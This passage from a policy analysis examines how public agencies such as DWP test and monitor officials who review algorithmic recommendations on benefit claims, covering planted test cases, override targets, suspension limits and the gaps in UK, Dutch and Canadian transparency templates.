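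The 60% minimum is a policy choice, and it allows up to 400 wrong outcomes a year. Improving the software can be as effective as improving the review. If the error rate falls from 5% to 4% and officials still catch 70%, 240 mistakes get through. To get the same result with the old software, officials would have to catch 76%.

All of this assumes that planted mistakes resemble real ones. Suppose officials catch 90% of obvious mistakes and 50% of subtle ones. A test with equal numbers of each would show them catching 70%. If four in five real mistakes are subtle, officials catch 58%, and 420 of every 1,000 reach claimants. The agency should therefore copy its test cases from mistakes that appeals and random checks have uncovered.

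The results can describe the whole office but not one official. For an official who catches seven out of ten, the confidence interval runs from 40% to 89%, which is too wide to justify a reprimand or a bonus.

### Is it fair to plant errors?

Planting errors means deceiving staff, even if only briefly. Some officials will feel that managers are trying to trap them, and a manager who wants to get rid of someone could use the results that way. DWP already mixes unlabelled control cases into the work of officials who review advances, but those are real requests. Invented claims with deliberate mistakes need stricter rules:

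- Staff and their union know in advance that test cases exist and what they are for, though not which cases they are.
- The official learns the answer soon after deciding.
- Managers receive results for the office only, and nobody may use them for discipline or pay.
- Test cases count towards the daily maximum of 16.
- The software blocks any payment or letter, and removes the case from official statistics.
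- Nobody alters the recommendation on a real person's claim.

The last rule makes the test less realistic. A careful official may try to phone the invented claimant, so the agency needs a colleague ready to play the part. Otherwise, the test would penalise the officials who check most thoroughly. Using old, anonymised files instead would create the same problem, because officials couldn't question those claimants either.

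Some planted cases should include correct recommendations. Otherwise, an official who recognises a test case will know to reject the recommendation, and the agency won't learn how often officials overrule correct ones.

An agency could avoid deception by running announced tests in a training room. These would be useful for training, but they would probably overstate what officials catch when they are busy and don't know someone is watching. Hidden tests seem justified under these rules because 300 wrong outcomes a year do far more harm than an open policy of occasional test cases.

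### Why an override target fails

A manager who knows that 5% of recommendations are wrong might expect officials to override 5% of them. The invented offices below each handle 20,000 recommendations, 1,000 of them wrong:

| Office | Overrides | Wrong advice corrected | Correct advice overturned | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 (5%) | 700 | 300 | 600 |
| B | 1,000 (5%) | 200 | 800 | 1,600 |
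| C | 700 (3.5%) | 700 | 0 | 300 |

Offices A and B both meet the target, but B would have done better to accept every recommendation. Office C misses the target and has the best results. Once the target affects appraisals, officials who are short of overrides in March can make a few harmless ones to meet it. The target also goes out of date whenever the software improves.

A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If one office's rate drops from 4% to 1% in a month, the cause may be a better system, a new manager or a heavier caseload. The owner can find out by reading a sample of the cases where staff accepted the recommendation, as well as the overrides.

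### When to switch the system off

DWP retrains its advances model if performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities, but its public record of the tool includes no condition for switching the model off. Its fairness assessment found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although officials rejected the referred requests at the same rate in both groups. The model also referred some age groups more often, and those referrals were less often correct. In 2025, the department decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime.

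One argument for that choice is that the median delay was one day when an official approved a request the model had flagged. DWP also argues that demanding evidence from everyone would burden all honest claimants. But retraining doesn't help people the model selects before the new version is ready. The second specification switches to random selection, so the agency can stop using a faulty model without checking everybody.

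The limit of 1.25 comes from DWP, which treats a ratio between two groups as notable if it falls outside 0.80 to 1.25. DWP could apply this test to only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the high-risk claimants had answered its equality questions.

For new claims, independent reviewers check 400 random recommendations each quarter. At the normal error rate of 5%, they would expect to find 20 mistakes, and would find 32 or more by chance less than once in 100 quarters. If the error rate doubled to 10%, they would find 32 or more about nine times in ten. A lower limit of 25, instead of 32, would detect smaller changes but would stop a sound system much more often, and each stop would make claimants wait longer.

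Owners may object that a fixed limit ignores circumstances, since a batch of badly scanned forms could produce 32 mistakes in a week and never recur. But an owner under pressure to deliver savings can find such an explanation for almost any bad result. A reasonable compromise is to suspend the system automatically and let the owner restart it after sending written reasons to the auditor. The owner should also have staff re-examine adverse decisions that relied on the faulty version.

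### What the published templates leave out

Governments already publish forms for describing such systems. British central departments must complete records under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). Six fields cover the decision process: how the tool fits in, what information it provides, what humans decide and review, how often staff use it, what training they need, and how people can appeal. The government suggests about 150 words in total for all six. In its fictional example, a council uses a tool to allocate school places and monitors overrides and successful appeals. Both figures can look good even when many mistakes go undetected.

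The consultation version of the *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), from the Dutch interior ministry (MinBZK), includes one free-text field of up to 2,500 characters on human intervention for the Dutch register. The ministry expects agencies to record in their internal registers who is responsible for an algorithm.

Canada's impact assessment, the questionnaire that sets a system's impact level, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts even a summary as partial automation if it contributes to an officer's decision. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* instructs departments to pick the option with the lowest score when they do not know an answer. This is cautious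 for safeguard questions, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer than the department knows it to be.

| Item in the specifications | UK record | Dutch register | Canadian assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official's part | Own field | One free-text field | Covered |
| Who is responsible | Role title | Internal registers only | Name of a senior official |
| Officials' training | Own field | No field | Not among the listed areas |
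| Time per case; order of file and advice; tests of officials; suspension conditions | No field | No field | Not among the listed areas |

The Canadian column is based on the government's overview of the questionnaire, and individual questions may touch on some of these points. British and Dutch agencies could also volunteer the information in the free-text fields. But agencies may not provide information even where there is a field for it. In its record for the advances model, DWP entered "N/A" under required training and withheld how often staff use the tool.

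Canada also has a public register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which include each system's capabilities, data sources, developer and results. The researchers found that the register obscures officials' discretion, their training and how they handle uncertainty. They studied only the entries, not the systems in use, so a department may have good arrangements that it never described.

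Registers can still improve practice inside an agency. De Troya and colleagues cite research in which filling in an entry prompted organisations to list their algorithms and identify the risks. Registers are less useful to outsiders. An ombudsman's researcher in the de Troya study said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", because ombudsmen want to know how a system affects the citizen.

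Agencies have good reason to withhold the selection criteria, since publishing them could help fraudsters. But a fraudster gains little from learning that officials have 27 minutes for a claim and read the documents first. The UK government advises that information about a tool's place in the decision process may be safe to release even where technical details are not. The catch rate is more sensitive, since a low figure could encourage false claims. An agency could give the exact result to its auditor and publish only whether officials passed.
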